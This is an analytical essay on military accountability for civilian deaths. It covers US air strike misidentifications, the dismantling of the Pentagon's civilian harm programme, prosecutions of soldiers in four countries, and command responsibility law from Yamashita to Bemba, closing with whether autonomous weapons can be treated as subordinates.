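American forces carried out more than 50,000 air strikes in Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan in about five years. Suppose every officer who approved a strike was justifiably 98% sure of his target, a figure invented for illustration. About 1,000 strikes would still have hit the wrong people, and it would be hard to blame any of the officers. Some real cases are similar. In March 2017 a team in Mosul twice held its fire because civilians had come into view, then fired at a mortar and killed a man who had wandered in with a cart. More than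 half of the credible cases of civilian harm involved people who entered the area after the weapon had left the aircraft, but these cases account for only about 10% of the deaths and injuries that the military acknowledged.

The defence is sound against anyone who infers guilt from the number of deaths, but much of Khan's evidence concerns what the strike teams knew beforehand. In March 2017 American forces attacked two supposed Islamic State headquarters in Tabqa, Syria. The intelligence on each came from a single months-old report. According to the file on one building, there was "insufficient" evidence that only Islamic State used it. The team had one minute of video of that building and less than two minutes of the other. A reviewer could have criticised these decisions before any bomb fell. Haste does not explain most misidentifications either, since at the sites the reporters visited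 they were as common in strikes planned far in advance as in hurried ones.

Neither civilian deaths nor an official's regret can establish whether anyone was at fault, so someone has to find out what the people involved knew. The military recommended a full investigation in fewer than one in eight credible cases. In the rest, it had little basis for saying whether the mistake was honest, careless or reckless.

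Repetition matters too, though more for governments than for individual officers. In the invented example, no officer can tell which of his strikes will be among the 1,000, but headquarters can predict roughly how many there will be and study what causes them. Hathaway and Khan argue that international law makes states responsible for preventing some of these mistakes. Hathaway wrote the part of their article on reform alone, because Khan, as a journalist, stayed out of it. There Hathaway also argues that convicting more individuals will not reduce errors that come from faulty systems, and would instead emphasise the state's legal obligation to correct those systems. This seems right about most of the errors in Khan's records, but it means the law has to be enforced against governments instead of officers, which is still a problem.

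### The 2022 plan and its collapse

Investigations can save lives without leading to punishment if the military learns from them, but for years it learned little. Only about a quarter of the cases in Khan's records included further review, recommendations or lessons. In 2018 Lawrence Lewis, a researcher on a Joint Chiefs of Staff study, tried to analyse the assessments together to find common causes, but the study's report omitted most of his findings.

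The Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan*, released in August 2022, was the first serious attempt to change this across the department. It provided for the assessment cells, teams to study civilian life around possible targets, and a research and training centre. It also called for "red teams" to challenge the identification of a target before an attack, which directly addresses the kind of error made at Kabul. The plan drew on nine studies going back to 2013, so the military had known many of the lessons for years. Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector's Report*, by a staff member of the advocacy group Center for Civilians in Conflict (CIVIC), attributes the plan to press reports of botched strikes and pressure from campaigners.

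By October 2024 the department had filled nearly all of the plan's 166 positions, according to CIVIC (2024). The DoD Inspector General (2026), the department's internal watchdog, confirmed that practice had begun to change. For example, the command responsible for the most sensitive special operations had added training on cognitive bias to its mission rehearsals. But only three of the ten combatant commands could show that their operational plans even partly accounted for the civilian environment. The department had also rejected a recommendation from Congress's auditors to set performance measures for the plan, so it is very hard to tell whether the plan reduced civilian deaths while it lasted.

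Early in 2025 the new defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, asked eleven commands whether to cut the programme's staff by 65%, reduce it to a small office in Washington or abolish it. Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) reports that nine chose the 65% cut, which preserved the most, and two rejected all three options. Central Command warned of "an increased risk of target misidentification". Hegseth instead cut the staff from just under 200 to about two dozen. Central Command, which had said it needed at least nine of its 16 specialists, kept one. The Army stopped paying for a database that would have let analysts compare incidents across commands. Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon also developed an AI assistant to speed up the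 work.

In May 2026 the inspector general concluded that the department had not fully met any of the plan's 11 objectives by the September 2025 deadline. Slow hiring and weak oversight had caused delays before Hegseth arrived, but most of the objectives were more than half complete in February 2025, and work then stalled or went backwards. Federal law still requires the department to have a civilian casualty policy and to run the research centre, and the inspector general asked for a plan to comply. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, argued that no plan was needed because the department had appointed the required official and the centre still had full-time staff. The inspector general disagreed, but could only list the recommendation as unresolved and ask again.

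The Pentagon has acknowledged killing 153 civilians in 2025, a figure that leaves out its attacks on boats in the Caribbean and Pacific (CBS News, *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says*, 2026). On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, an American strike hit a school in Minab and killed more than 100 children. Early accounts of the military's investigation, which was still not public in late August, attribute the strike to outdated intelligence. Current and former officials told Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, that the abandoned policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the preceding year. The programme's specialists were there to catch errors like the one at Minab, but similar errors happened before the cuts, and some of the officials had worked on the programme, so the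 strike doesn't prove them right.

The cuts also affected what happened after strikes. A senator asked Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, whether his staff had looked into public reports of nearly 40 strikes on schools and hospitals in Iran. Just Security reports that he said they had not, although department policy required it. Five days later he testified that he and his team had spent the weekend on the assessments and that only the report about Minab matched an American strike.

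In April 2026 Colby proposed restarting the programme with 70 full-time staff to handle investigations, reports to Congress and payments to victims. At the end of August the Pentagon was still considering a partial revival, according to WJCT's *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (2026).

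## Soldiers suspected of war crimes, from allegation to sentence

An officer who approves a mistaken air strike can usually say that he never meant to kill civilians, but a soldier who shoots a bound prisoner can't, so if armies punish anyone reliably, it should be him. The best evidence on whether the United States does so comes from the investigative podcast *In the Dark*. Its reporters, led by Parker Yesko, spent four years getting records from the military, often by suing for them. The Pulitzer Center's *The War Crimes That the Military Buried* (2024) reports the results.

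### From 781 cases to 130 convictions

The reporters looked for cases in Iraq and Afghanistan after 11 September 2001 in which the military had investigated alleged violence by its members or a death in its custody. The cases they found involve more than 1,800 alleged victims.

| Stage | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Cases the military investigated | 781 |
| Cases investigators dismissed because they did not believe a crime had occurred | at least 65% (about 508) |
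| Cases with probable cause to believe there was a crime, a breach of the rules of engagement or unjustified force | 151 |
| Alleged perpetrators in those 151 cases | 572 |
| Alleged perpetrators convicted | 130 |
| Alleged perpetrators sentenced to confinement | fewer than 1 in 5 |
| Median term of confinement | 8 months |

Some of the dismissed allegations came from soldiers themselves, who came home and told women, health workers or job interviewers that they had murdered civilians or prisoners. Investigators reported that they could not substantiate these confessions. They also accepted many shootings of drivers at checkpoints as legitimate escalations of force. They were probably right in some of these cases, since a man may invent a murder to impress a woman, and a car that ignores a signal to stop may contain a bomb. But the database records only what investigators concluded, so it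 can't show how many of the dismissed cases were real crimes.

These figures allow a rough version of the expected-sanction calculation. Investigators found probable cause in 19% of cases, and courts convicted 23% of the suspects in those cases. Multiplying the two gives a suspect a 4.4% chance of conviction at the start of an investigation. His chance of confinement is below 4%, and with a typical term of eight months, his expected sanction is about nine days. (The median hides a few very long sentences, so the true average is higher.)

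Multiplying the two percentages gives only a rough estimate, because the 19% is a share of cases and the 23% is a share of people. The result is accurate only if the other 630 cases averaged as many suspects as the 151, which had almost four each. If they had only one each, there were about 1,200 suspects altogether and courts convicted 11% of them. The chance of conviction for someone under investigation was therefore probably between 4% and 11%.

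The chance that a soldier who commits a war crime is convicted may be higher or lower than these figures suggest, because some suspects were innocent and some crimes were never reported. The 23% is easier to interpret, because military investigators had found probable cause in those cases. But probable cause is a much weaker standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt, so a fair court would have acquitted some of these men. Many of the men were penalised without being convicted, because commanders can impose extra duty, demotions or reprimands themselves. John Roman, a specialist in criminal justice statistics who analysed the database for the reporters, said that conviction and sentencing rates were far below those for comparable crimes in civilian courts.

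The database leaves out drone strikes, which the military doesn't usually treat as crimes, and non-violent offences such as theft. It also leaves out incidents that nobody reported or that the journalists could not find. The missing cases probably include few convictions, because the military keeps records of convictions longer and releases them more freely. It withholds records of acquittals and often destroys the files of cases it dropped. A complete list would therefore probably show a lower conviction rate.

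No such list exists, although the Pentagon has required each service to keep one since 1974. When the reporters asked the Department of the Navy for its collection, the department replied that it had found the depository but that it contained no records.

### My Lai and Haditha

The 1974 rule was a response to the My Lai massacre of March 1968, in which American soldiers killed hundreds of unarmed people in a South Vietnamese village. The Army pursued some two dozen men over the killings and their concealment, but convicted only one. In 1971 a court martial sentenced Lieutenant William Calley to life imprisonment for murdering at least 22 villagers. A separate court martial later acquitted his company commander, Ernest Medina. Many Americans saw Calley as a scapegoat. President Nixon moved him from jail to house arrest within days, the Army cut his sentence to 20 years and then to ten, and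 he was free on parole before the end of 1974.

In *Taming America's Warriors*, a history of how the American military has dealt with war crimes since 1943, Hamm (2025) argues that outside influences affect how well the military protects civilians. Calley's case is a good example. The court imposed about as severe a sentence as it could, but politicians undid most of it.

The Haditha case better illustrates how these prosecutions usually fail, because it collapsed before producing much of a sentence to undo. In November 2005, a roadside bomb in this Iraqi town killed a popular Marine. Over the next few hours, his comrades killed 24 civilians in the street and in nearby houses. The youngest was three and the oldest was in his seventies. President Bush promised that anyone who had done wrong would be punished, and in December 2006 prosecutors charged eight Marines, four for the shootings and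 four officers for their handling of the aftermath.

McBrien, Baran and colleagues (2024), in *A New Database of Possible U.S. War Crimes*, describe what happened to the charges:

- The military dropped its cases against one of the alleged shooters and the company commander before either had an evidentiary hearing.
- General James Mattis, who later became defense secretary, dismissed the charges against another alleged shooter and wrote to him that he was innocent in Mattis's eyes.
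- One officer's case collapsed over unlawful command influence, meaning improper pressure on a case from senior officers.
- A court martial acquitted another officer.
- Prosecutors used members of the squad, some with immunity, as witnesses against their squad leader, Sergeant Frank Wuterich.

Wuterich did not go on trial until early 2012, and by then he faced much less serious charges than in 2006. Halfway through, he made a deal with prosecutors to plead guilty to a single count of negligent dereliction of duty. The judge demoted him, a sentence his own lawyer called "essentially a parking ticket".

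A shortage of evidence doesn't seem to explain this. Madeleine Baran, who reported the story with Yesko, considered the criminal investigation quite thorough. Survivors had given depositions that prosecutors could have used at the trial, but the jury never heard them. Prosecutors also removed the names of the dead from the charges. All the jurors were military, and some stayed on the jury after saying they were more inclined to believe a Marine than an Iraqi. The prosecutors declined to speak to the podcast, so their reasons are unknown. They may have concluded that such a jury would never convict on Iraqi testimony.

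Under the system that dealt with Haditha, the senior commander who decided whether a case went to trial was also responsible for winning a war and keeping up morale, unlike a civilian prosecutor. Yesko noted that Mattis wrote little in his letter about the facts of the case and much more about how hard the troops' job was. Congress has since moved these decisions to independent military prosecutors for murder and some other serious crimes, but only for offences committed after late 2023, so there is very little experience of how they treat killings in war.

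The military has offered little explanation for its record. The reporters sent all four services a summary of their findings and offered to present the details. None accepted, and the Army replied that it holds its people to "the highest standards of personal conduct".

American courts sometimes convict soldiers suspected of war crimes. Prosecutors charged 12 soldiers in connection with the killing of three Afghan civilians for sport in Maiwand District, and courts convicted three of the soldiers of murder, one of involuntary manslaughter and seven of taking part in a cover-up. But a pardon can cut short a sentence or prevent a trial. SBS's *How Australia's investigations into alleged misconduct in Afghanistan differ to the world's* (2026) reports that in 2019 President Trump pardoned two soldiers implicated in war crimes in Afghanistan. One was serving a 19-year sentence for murder, and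 the other had not yet been tried.

### Britain

Britain has spent more than a decade investigating its soldiers' conduct in Iraq and Afghanistan. The government's Iraq Historic Allegations Team examined more than 3,000 allegations of killing and mistreatment. Its first investigators came from the Royal Military Police, but in 2011 the Court of Appeal ruled that the team was not independent enough, because the military police had been involved in the events in Iraq. Naval police replaced them in 2012. *Henriques Review Report*, an official review of British military justice by the retired judge Richard Henriques, notes that the historical investigations had led to no prosecutions, although courts martial had convicted a small number of soldiers during the wars.

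Some people infer from this that the allegations were false, and others that the investigators failed. Henriques thought that in many cases the evidence could neither support a charge nor disprove the allegation. In December 2020 the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) found a reasonable basis to believe that British troops in Iraq had committed wilful killing, torture and rape. According to REDRESS, which represents torture survivors, she also found that the army's initial response showed "a lack of a genuine effort" to investigate independently or impartially. She nevertheless closed her examination. The ICC can take over only if a state is unwilling or unable to act itself, and it says she judged none of the potential cases admissible at that time. Human Rights Watch (2020) warned that the decision would look like a double standard.

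The Afghan cases concern night raids by special forces, including the Special Air Service (SAS). In *Report to the Independent Inquiry Relating to Afghanistan*, Pughsley (2024), a former chief constable, reviewed how the Royal Military Police investigated these cases. Pughsley found that senior officers knew of concerns by March 2011. That month, one officer wrote down an allegation that soldiers were arbitrarily killing men of fighting age, and the document went into a restricted security compartment. In 11 raids, the number of people killed also appeared not to match the number of weapons recovered. The military police opened their investigation, Operation Northmoor, three years later.

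By then investigators had lost nearly all chance of forensic evidence. When they interviewed the soldiers, about seven years after the raids, the soldiers consistently said they couldn't remember particular operations. The investigators never treated the 11 raids as a linked series, so they did not look for a pattern. They also never seized a special forces computer server that they had asked to search. Forces News reports that data on the server had been deleted, in what the military police called "direct disobeyance" of their demand to preserve it, and that the military police were then told to take no action. The head of the military police closed Northmoor in July 2019 without referring anyone for prosecution, while a team was still interviewing witnesses in Afghanistan.

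Pughsley's description of the investigation as "fundamentally poorly resourced" is easier to believe than the claim in the Ministry of Defence's *Operation NORTHMOOR Executive Summary* that it was "fully resourced throughout its existence". The summary also records that the investigation had no fully established site until August 2016, more than two years after it began, and that illness forced several of its leaders to leave.

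He compared it with Operation Cestro, an investigation of a single raid in October 2012 that began within weeks. Starting early helped investigators obtain far better witness statements and forensic exhibits, and they referred three cases to prosecutors for murder and perverting the course of justice. The prosecutors decided that the evidence was still insufficient, so there was no trial.

A public inquiry has been examining the raids since December 2022. Lawyers for the families count at least 80 suspicious deaths in more than 30 operations (Afghanistan Analysts Network, *Alleged war crimes and cover-ups by Britain’s special forces*, 2025). By September 2026 the inquiry had cost £58 million and had not published any findings (Overton, *£58m and counting*, 2026). Most of the SAS personnel it approached refused to answer questions. In October 2026 a military police investigator accused senior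 officers of obstructing the original murder inquiry (Overton, *Military police investigator accuses senior officers of obstructing SAS murder inquiry*, 2026). The public inquiry has not ruled on that accusation or on whether the killings were unlawful.

### Australia

Australia has publicly gone further than its allies in pursuing suspected war crimes by its soldiers. In November 2020 an inquiry led by the judge Paul Brereton for the military's inspector general found credible information that special forces had unlawfully killed 39 people in Afghanistan. It described patrol commanders who ordered junior soldiers to get their first kill by shooting a prisoner, and soldiers who planted weapons on the dead. It recommended that police investigate 19 people. The government set up an agency outside the military to do so with the federal police.

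The Office of the Special Investigator's *Former Australian soldier arrested over alleged war crimes* (2026) reports that by April 2026 the agency had opened 53 investigations and shelved 39 for lack of evidence, while ten were continuing. (The number shelved matches the number of deaths only by coincidence.) The other four investigations led to charges against two men. Oliver Schulz, arrested in 2023 over a killing in 2012, will go on trial in February 2027. Ben Roberts-Smith, the country's most decorated living soldier, faces five counts of murder over the deaths of unarmed detainees in 2009 and 2012. The New Daily's *'Never committed a war crime': Roberts-Smith argues* (2026) reports his denial. In his earlier defamation case against newspapers, a judge found him responsible for several killings, but a civil court needs only to find that something is more likely than not. More than five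 years after Brereton reported, the investigations have produced no convictions.

O'Brien (2026), in *Australia's 'Most Decorated' Soldier Charged with Five War Crimes of Murder*, explains some of the reasons these cases are hard to build. Investigators can't safely visit the scenes or contact people in Afghanistan directly, and they have no bullets or post-mortem reports. They had to rely largely on other people's testimony and the military's own reports, which may describe a murdered prisoner as an armed enemy. Brereton could compel soldiers to answer his questions, but prosecutors can't use those answers against the men who gave them. Delay can also harm the accused. In The Nightly's *RSL President slams 10-year wait for charges from war crimes investigations*, the head of Australia's main veterans' organisation, a former SAS officer, called the wait an "unacceptable injustice" and said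 investigators should charge people or drop the cases.

### Israel

Few complaints against Israeli soldiers lead to prosecution. The Israeli rights group Yesh Din obtained army data showing 1,260 complaints between 2017 and 2021 that soldiers had harmed Palestinians or their property. Military police opened investigations into about a fifth of them, and 11 complaints, or 0.9%, led to an indictment. This rate is lower than the American one, but the two aren't comparable because the Israeli complaints include minor offences and nobody had screened them first.

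Action on Armed Violence (AOAV), the British research charity where Overton works, followed a much smaller group of cases after the war in Gaza began. It found English-language news reports of 52 incidents between October 2023 and June 2025 that the Israeli army had said it was investigating or would investigate. They involved the deaths of about 1,300 Palestinians. One case ended in a seven-month prison sentence for a reservist who had abused detainees, and five others ended in some finding of fault. The army had closed seven without finding a violation. The remaining 39 were still under review or had no reported outcome. Investigators may yet find fault in some of these, so the low rate of fault findings partly reflects how recent the incidents were.

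Judging by its own figures, the army seems to scrutinize its conduct in detention more closely than in combat. In August 2024 it reported 74 criminal investigations arising from the war, of which 52 concerned the death or mistreatment of detainees and only a small number the use of force. The army says this is because a civilian death in combat does not by itself suggest a crime. A fact-finding team first examines the incident, and the army's chief lawyer, the Military Advocate General, then decides whether to open a criminal investigation. This process is reasonable in principle, but it can take months, which gives soldiers time to agree on a story. The Military Advocate General also advises the army on what it may lawfully attack, and so may have to decide whether to investigate a strike that followed that advice.

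### What armies could not do and what they chose not to do

The same few problems recur in all four countries, and some of them are nobody's fault, because no reform could give military police in a war zone the working conditions of police at home. Henriques points out that witnesses have no emergency number to call, so military police usually learn of a killing from the unit involved. They also depend on that unit's superiors for vehicles and guards. One former commander told him that early in the Iraq war it took an entire battalion to protect investigators as they moved around. Families in Iraq and Afghanistan buried their dead within 24 hours, usually without a proper post-mortem.

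But an army's delays can cause a real lack of evidence. By the time Northmoor's investigators reached the soldiers, they could not recover what they needed. A prosecutor who rejects such a case for insufficient evidence may be honest, even though the evidence disappeared because officers had kept an allegation to themselves for three years. The 39 shelved Australian investigations and many of the American dismissals may include cases like this, so a finding of "insufficient evidence" does not show that an army did all it could.

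Video evidence can make a large difference in these cases. In 2013 a British court martial convicted a Royal Marine, Alexander Blackman, of murdering a wounded Afghan prisoner, because a comrade's helmet camera had recorded the killing. An appeal court later reduced the conviction to manslaughter. An Israeli military court convicted Elor Azaria of manslaughter after a Palestinian volunteer filmed him shooting a wounded attacker lying on the ground in Hebron. Film of the killing also exists in the Schulz case. Henriques recommended that Britain seriously consider requiring soldiers to wear cameras and keeping the footage. That would remove some of the difficulty of investigating in a war zone, provided suspects don't control the recordings.

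Armies have more choice about who investigates. Britain chose to have military police investigate events in which their own branch had taken part, and changed this only after a court objected. It has since created a Defence Serious Crime Unit, which Henriques wanted to be independent of the chain of command and of the people it investigates. He also proposed making it an offence for service personnel not to report a war crime, because he doubted that training alone would overcome their loyalty to their own units.

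Outcomes after an investigation are also mostly a matter of choice. In the 151 American cases, investigators had already decided that something was seriously wrong, yet more than three quarters of the suspects were not convicted. Weak evidence must explain some of these outcomes. In other cases, commanders chose a reprimand over a trial or, as at Haditha, dropped the charges.

An informal punishment that every offender expects, such as a quick demotion, might deter more than a long sentence that hardly anyone receives, given the evidence that certainty matters more than severity. But American commanders impose informal punishments at their own discretion, and the records are largely secret. A reprimand can't deter soldiers elsewhere in the army who never hear about it, and those who do hear of a mild penalty for killing a prisoner may conclude that the killing was not very serious.

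Soldiers may still take the risk of punishment into account even though few are convicted. The Australians who allegedly planted weapons on dead prisoners would have had little reason to do so if they had expected no investigation. They seem to have feared one enough to prepare for it, but not enough to spare the prisoners. In such a unit, soldiers may respond to the threat of punishment by inventing better cover stories, making the next killing harder to prove.

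The men pardoned in 2019 were a tiny fraction of the 572 suspects in the database, but far more soldiers hear about pardons than about an ordinary court martial. A president who grants a pardon can signal to every soldier that a murder conviction may not stand, and he does so by choice, not because witnesses or forensic evidence are lacking.

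## When commanders answer for the crimes of their troops

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a court can also punish an officer for failing to prevent or punish his subordinates' crimes, even if he neither killed anyone nor ordered a killing. The doctrine is attractive as a deterrent because a colonel who fears prison may restrain several hundred soldiers whom nobody else is watching. Some lawyers also hope it can close the responsibility gap by making officers answer for their autonomous weapons much as they answer for their troops.

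### Yamashita and Medina

General Tomoyuki Yamashita commanded Japan's forces in the Philippines from October 1944. Troops there murdered many thousands of civilians, in Manila and in the provinces. In December 1945, an American military commission of five generals convicted him of failing to control the troops and sentenced him to death. Prosecutors did not prove that he had ordered the killing of civilians, and the commission never clearly said that he had known of the killings. It based the conviction on how widespread they were and how little he had done to discover and stop them.

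Yamashita replied that American attacks had wrecked his communications, and that the killers in Manila were largely naval troops over whom he had little practical control. In February 1946 the US Supreme Court refused, by six votes to two, to set the verdict aside, and the Army hanged him later that month. The Court held that the laws of war require a commander to take the measures within his power to control his troops, and it declined to re-examine the evidence. Justice Frank Murphy wrote in dissent that American forces had done all they could to destroy Yamashita's ability to command, and that the United States was now condemning him for losing it.

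An American court martial applied a much narrower rule to Captain Ernest Medina in 1971. By the time the jury retired, the main charge was the involuntary manslaughter of at least 100 villagers at My Lai. Medina said he had realised what his company was doing too late to stop it. The judge told the jurors, all officers, that they could convict only if Medina actually knew his men were killing civilians, or were about to, and failed to act. Under the field manual the Army had used since 1956, a commander was also responsible if he should have known. The jurors acquitted Medina in about an hour.

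The judge's rule gives commanders an incentive not to ask what happened on last night's patrol, because they are liable only for crimes they actually knew about.

### What a prosecutor has to prove

The modern version of the doctrine comes mainly from the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY). Its leading case is named after Čelebići, a prison camp in central Bosnia where Bosnian Muslim and Croat forces held Serbs in 1992. Guards murdered, tortured and raped detainees. The trial judges set out the elements in 1998, and the ICTY (2008) repeated them in a later appeal. Besides proving that a subordinate is criminally responsible for something, the prosecution must show that:

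- the accused was that person's superior;
- he knew, or had reason to know, that the subordinate was about to commit a crime or had done so;
- he failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crime or punish the subordinate.

The first element depends on effective control, the actual ability to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes. Formal rank does not settle it. Prosecutors could not produce a written appointment making Zdravko Mucić the camp's commander, but the guards treated him as their commander and he could have disciplined them. The tribunal convicted him as their superior, and he was eventually sentenced to nine years, which also covered his own part in unlawfully confining civilians. It acquitted Zejnil Delalić, who coordinated the region's forces, because his considerable influence did not amount to command of the camp. Hazim Delić, the deputy commander, went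 to prison for murders and rapes he committed himself, but the judges were not satisfied that he commanded the guards.

In 2001, the Čelebići appeals judges held that a commander has "reason to know" only if he has information that puts him on notice. They rejected the prosecutors' argument that the term also covers a commander who neglected to find out what his men were doing. The judges said the information can be quite general, such as a report that some of his soldiers are violent or unstable, or had been drinking before a mission. According to *Had reason to know standard*, a digest by the IRMCT, the body that took over the tribunals' remaining work, information that justifies further inquiry is enough.

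The doctrine has no fixed list of the necessary and reasonable measures a commander must take. *Superior responsibility* quotes appeals judges who called the question of which measures qualify a matter "not of substantive law but of evidence". A lieutenant who cannot court-martial anyone may do enough by reporting a murder to his colonel, who usually has to do more because he has more power to act.

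### Article 28

Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the ICC, changed these tests. Heller explains in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that the test amounts to negligence for military commanders and recklessness for civilian superiors.

| | Yugoslavia tribunal | ICC, military commander | ICC, civilian superior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What he must have known about the crimes | Knew, or had reason to know | Knew, or should have known | Knew, or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them |
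| Duty to go looking for information | No | Yes, within reason | No |
| Must the crimes result from his failure of control? | No | Yes, though judges disagree about what this means | Same |

Suppose a colonel reads that a night raid killed eight men and recovered three rifles, like some of the British raids in Afghanistan. He probably has reason to know that something is wrong, so he would risk conviction under either test if the dead turned out to be murdered prisoners. If he never set up a system for reporting what his patrols recover, he has no such information and may not be liable under the ICTY test, but the ICC could still ask whether a competent colonel would have had such a system. A defence minister would be guilty at the ICC only if he knew about the murders, or saw clear signs of them and chose to ignore them.

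The causation requirement is awkward when a commander fails to punish a murder, because that failure cannot have caused a crime that had already happened. Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, describe wide disagreement among ICC judges on this issue. Some have asked whether the crimes would, with high probability, not have happened if the commander had done his duty, and others have said that no causal link is needed.

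### Orić and the missing culprit

Naser Orić commanded the Bosnian Muslim forces in the besieged enclave of Srebrenica. In the winter of 1992–93, Serbs held at the town's police station and in another building were beaten, and some died. The trial judges convicted Orić in 2006 of failing to prevent murder and cruel treatment, and sentenced him to two years in prison. The court released him at once because he had already spent three years in custody, according to IWPR's *Oric Acquitted in Appeals Hearing*.

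The case against Orić was indirect because the trial judges did not find that any of the attackers, who were guards and outsiders, answered to him. The judges did find that the military police ran the detention and owed the prisoners protection, and that Orić controlled the military police through his chiefs of staff. The link between Orić and the killings was therefore Atif Krdžić, the military police commander. The judges noted Krdžić's "conspicuous absence" from the cells while the killing and mistreatment got worse, and called Krdžić ultimately responsible.

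In July 2008 the ICTY appeals judges reversed the convictions because the trial judges had never said what crime Krdžić committed. Staying away while other people kill is not automatically a crime. It would have counted as aiding the killers only if he knew that his inaction helped them and it made a substantial difference, and the trial judges had found neither. The appeals judges accepted the length of the chain, since control can pass through intermediaries and whether it reaches the people at the bottom is a question of evidence.

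The trial judges also erred by examining only whether Orić knew that prisoners were being killed, and not whether he knew or had reason to know of Krdžić's criminal conduct. Prosecutors argued that the two were equivalent in a prison. The appeals judges answered that they are "distinct matters", although a court may sometimes infer one from the other. The commission that convicted Yamashita made no clear finding about what he knew of anyone's conduct, so its judgment would probably have failed this test.

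### Bemba and the remote commander

Jean-Pierre Bemba led a Congolese rebel movement with its own army. In October 2002 he sent about 1,500 men into the neighbouring Central African Republic to help its president resist a coup, and over the next five months they murdered, raped and pillaged. Bemba stayed mostly in Congo. In March 2016 the ICC convicted him under Article 28, and it later sentenced him to 18 years. He was the first person it had convicted as a commander.

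Bemba had publicly warned his troops, set up inquiries and written to a United Nations official. But according to an earlier ruling in the case, quoted by the Case Matrix Network, which compiles international case law, he had suspended only two commanders, and only seven soldiers had faced charges, all for pillaging. The trial judges thought these steps were inadequate and meant mainly to protect his movement's reputation.

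The appeals chamber acquitted Bemba in June 2018 by three votes to two. The majority first threw out most of the individual crimes because they fell outside the charges, leaving one murder, 20 rapes and five acts of pillaging. It then rejected the finding that he had failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures. It said the trial judges had paid too little attention to the difficulties he faced as a "remote commander" with troops in a foreign country. His ability to investigate there depended on the local authorities, and the trial judges had not properly addressed his claim that he had written to those authorities about the allegations. The majority also said that a commander need not take every conceivable measure and may consider how a measure would affect his military operations. It held that mixed motives do not make a measure inadequate, and that if an inquiry achieves little,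 a court must consider whether the commander knew of its defects and could have corrected them.

The dissenting judges, Sanji Monageng and Piotr Hofmański, would have upheld the conviction. They answered that the trial judges had considered the distance and still found, on ample evidence, that Bemba kept control of his men. He was in contact with his officers, his movement had its own courts, and he could bring the troops home, as he eventually did. They also accused the majority of retrying the case. Appeals judges normally overturn a trial court's factual finding only if no reasonable court could have reached it, a rule the ICTY had followed in Orić's appeal.

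The dissent seems stronger on the facts, since Bemba needed nobody's permission to withdraw his men or court-martial them at home. The majority had a better point about fairness, because a judge who knows how an inquiry turned out can always think of something else the commander might have done. But its approach helps a commander who sets up a weak inquiry and does not follow what becomes of it, because the prosecutor then has to prove that he knew it was weak.

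Distance would be less of an excuse for an officer who launches autonomous weapons from another country. He may not be able to visit the place they hit, but he can ground them with an order, and they may send back better records than Bemba got from his officers.

Bemba's acquittal left the ICC with no convictions under Article 28. Its judges have since cited the article as one basis for arrest warrants, including those for Vladimir Putin in 2023 and Benjamin Netanyahu in 2024. A warrant requires only reasonable grounds to believe that someone committed a crime, which is much less than the court needs to convict.

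### How often courts convict commanders

International courts convict most of the people they try. Smeulers and her co-authors (2013) counted 81 convictions among 118 people tried at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, where 18 trials were still going on, and 61 among 74 at the tribunal for Rwanda. They suggest that prosecutors chose cases in which they had enough evidence. But they also cite an estimate by the criminologist Christopher Mullins that fewer than 1% of people who commit international crimes have been brought to justice.

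Only a minority of these convictions depend on command responsibility. By September 2016, for example, the ICTY had convicted 32 people of direct responsibility for sexual violence, four of them also as superiors (ICTY, 2016). This is partly because of a rule about overlapping charges. Buchan and Tsagourias note that if a commander both ordered a massacre and failed to punish it, judges convict him for the order and treat his rank as a reason for a longer sentence. Counting only convictions for command responsibility therefore understates how many commanders went to prison.

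Convictions solely for failing as a superior are rarer still. The ICTY's trial judges convicted at least five people this way: Orić, Pavle Strugar, Enver Hadžihasanović, Amir Kubura and Rasim Delić. Orić won his appeal and Delić died before his was decided, so three of the five convictions survived. The trial sentences ranged from two to eight years and averaged about four. Smeulers and her co-authors put the average fixed sentence at the ICTY at 15.9 years. These men were answering for comparatively few crimes, so their short sentences do not show that judges regard a commander's failure as minor. At the Rwanda tribunal, appeals judges set aside the finding that Théoneste Bagosora, a senior defence official during the genocide, had ordered killings, but they held him responsible as a superior and still sentenced him to 35 years.

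National courts use the doctrine much less, at least against their own officers. American military law has no separate offence of command responsibility, so prosecutors usually bring charges such as dereliction of duty. They brought such charges against officers over the Haditha killings, but none of those officers was convicted. In Britain, Colonel Jorge Mendonça faced a court martial for negligently performing a duty after soldiers under his command beat Baha Mousa, an Iraqi hotel worker who died in their custody in 2003. The judge cleared him in 2007, ruling that he had no case to answer.

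Australia's Brereton inquiry found no evidence that officers above the patrol commanders knew of the alleged murders in Afghanistan or were recklessly indifferent to them, but Brereton thought they bore moral responsibility for what happened under their command. In 2024 the government stripped a small number of them of medals. Losing a medal is a real sanction for a career officer and doesn't require proof of anyone's state of mind, but it is far less severe than Yamashita's execution.

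The contrast between Yamashita and Medina is therefore fairly typical. Most of the convicted commanders faced foreign or international judges, often after losing a war or under heavy pressure from abroad. An officer in a powerful army that tries its own people has little reason to expect such a trial. If command responsibility deters him, it is probably because he fears for his career and reputation.

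### Can a weapon be a subordinate?

Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) argues that command responsibility and the other traditional forms of liability must evolve to deal with autonomous warfare. Buchan and Tsagourias think the existing doctrine can already handle much of it. They write about autonomous cyber weapons such as Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant. Once inside the plant's isolated network, Stuxnet had to find its targets without further instructions. In their view, a commander's relationship with such a weapon "resembles and replicates" his relationship with soldiers, who also make their own decisions within limits he sets.

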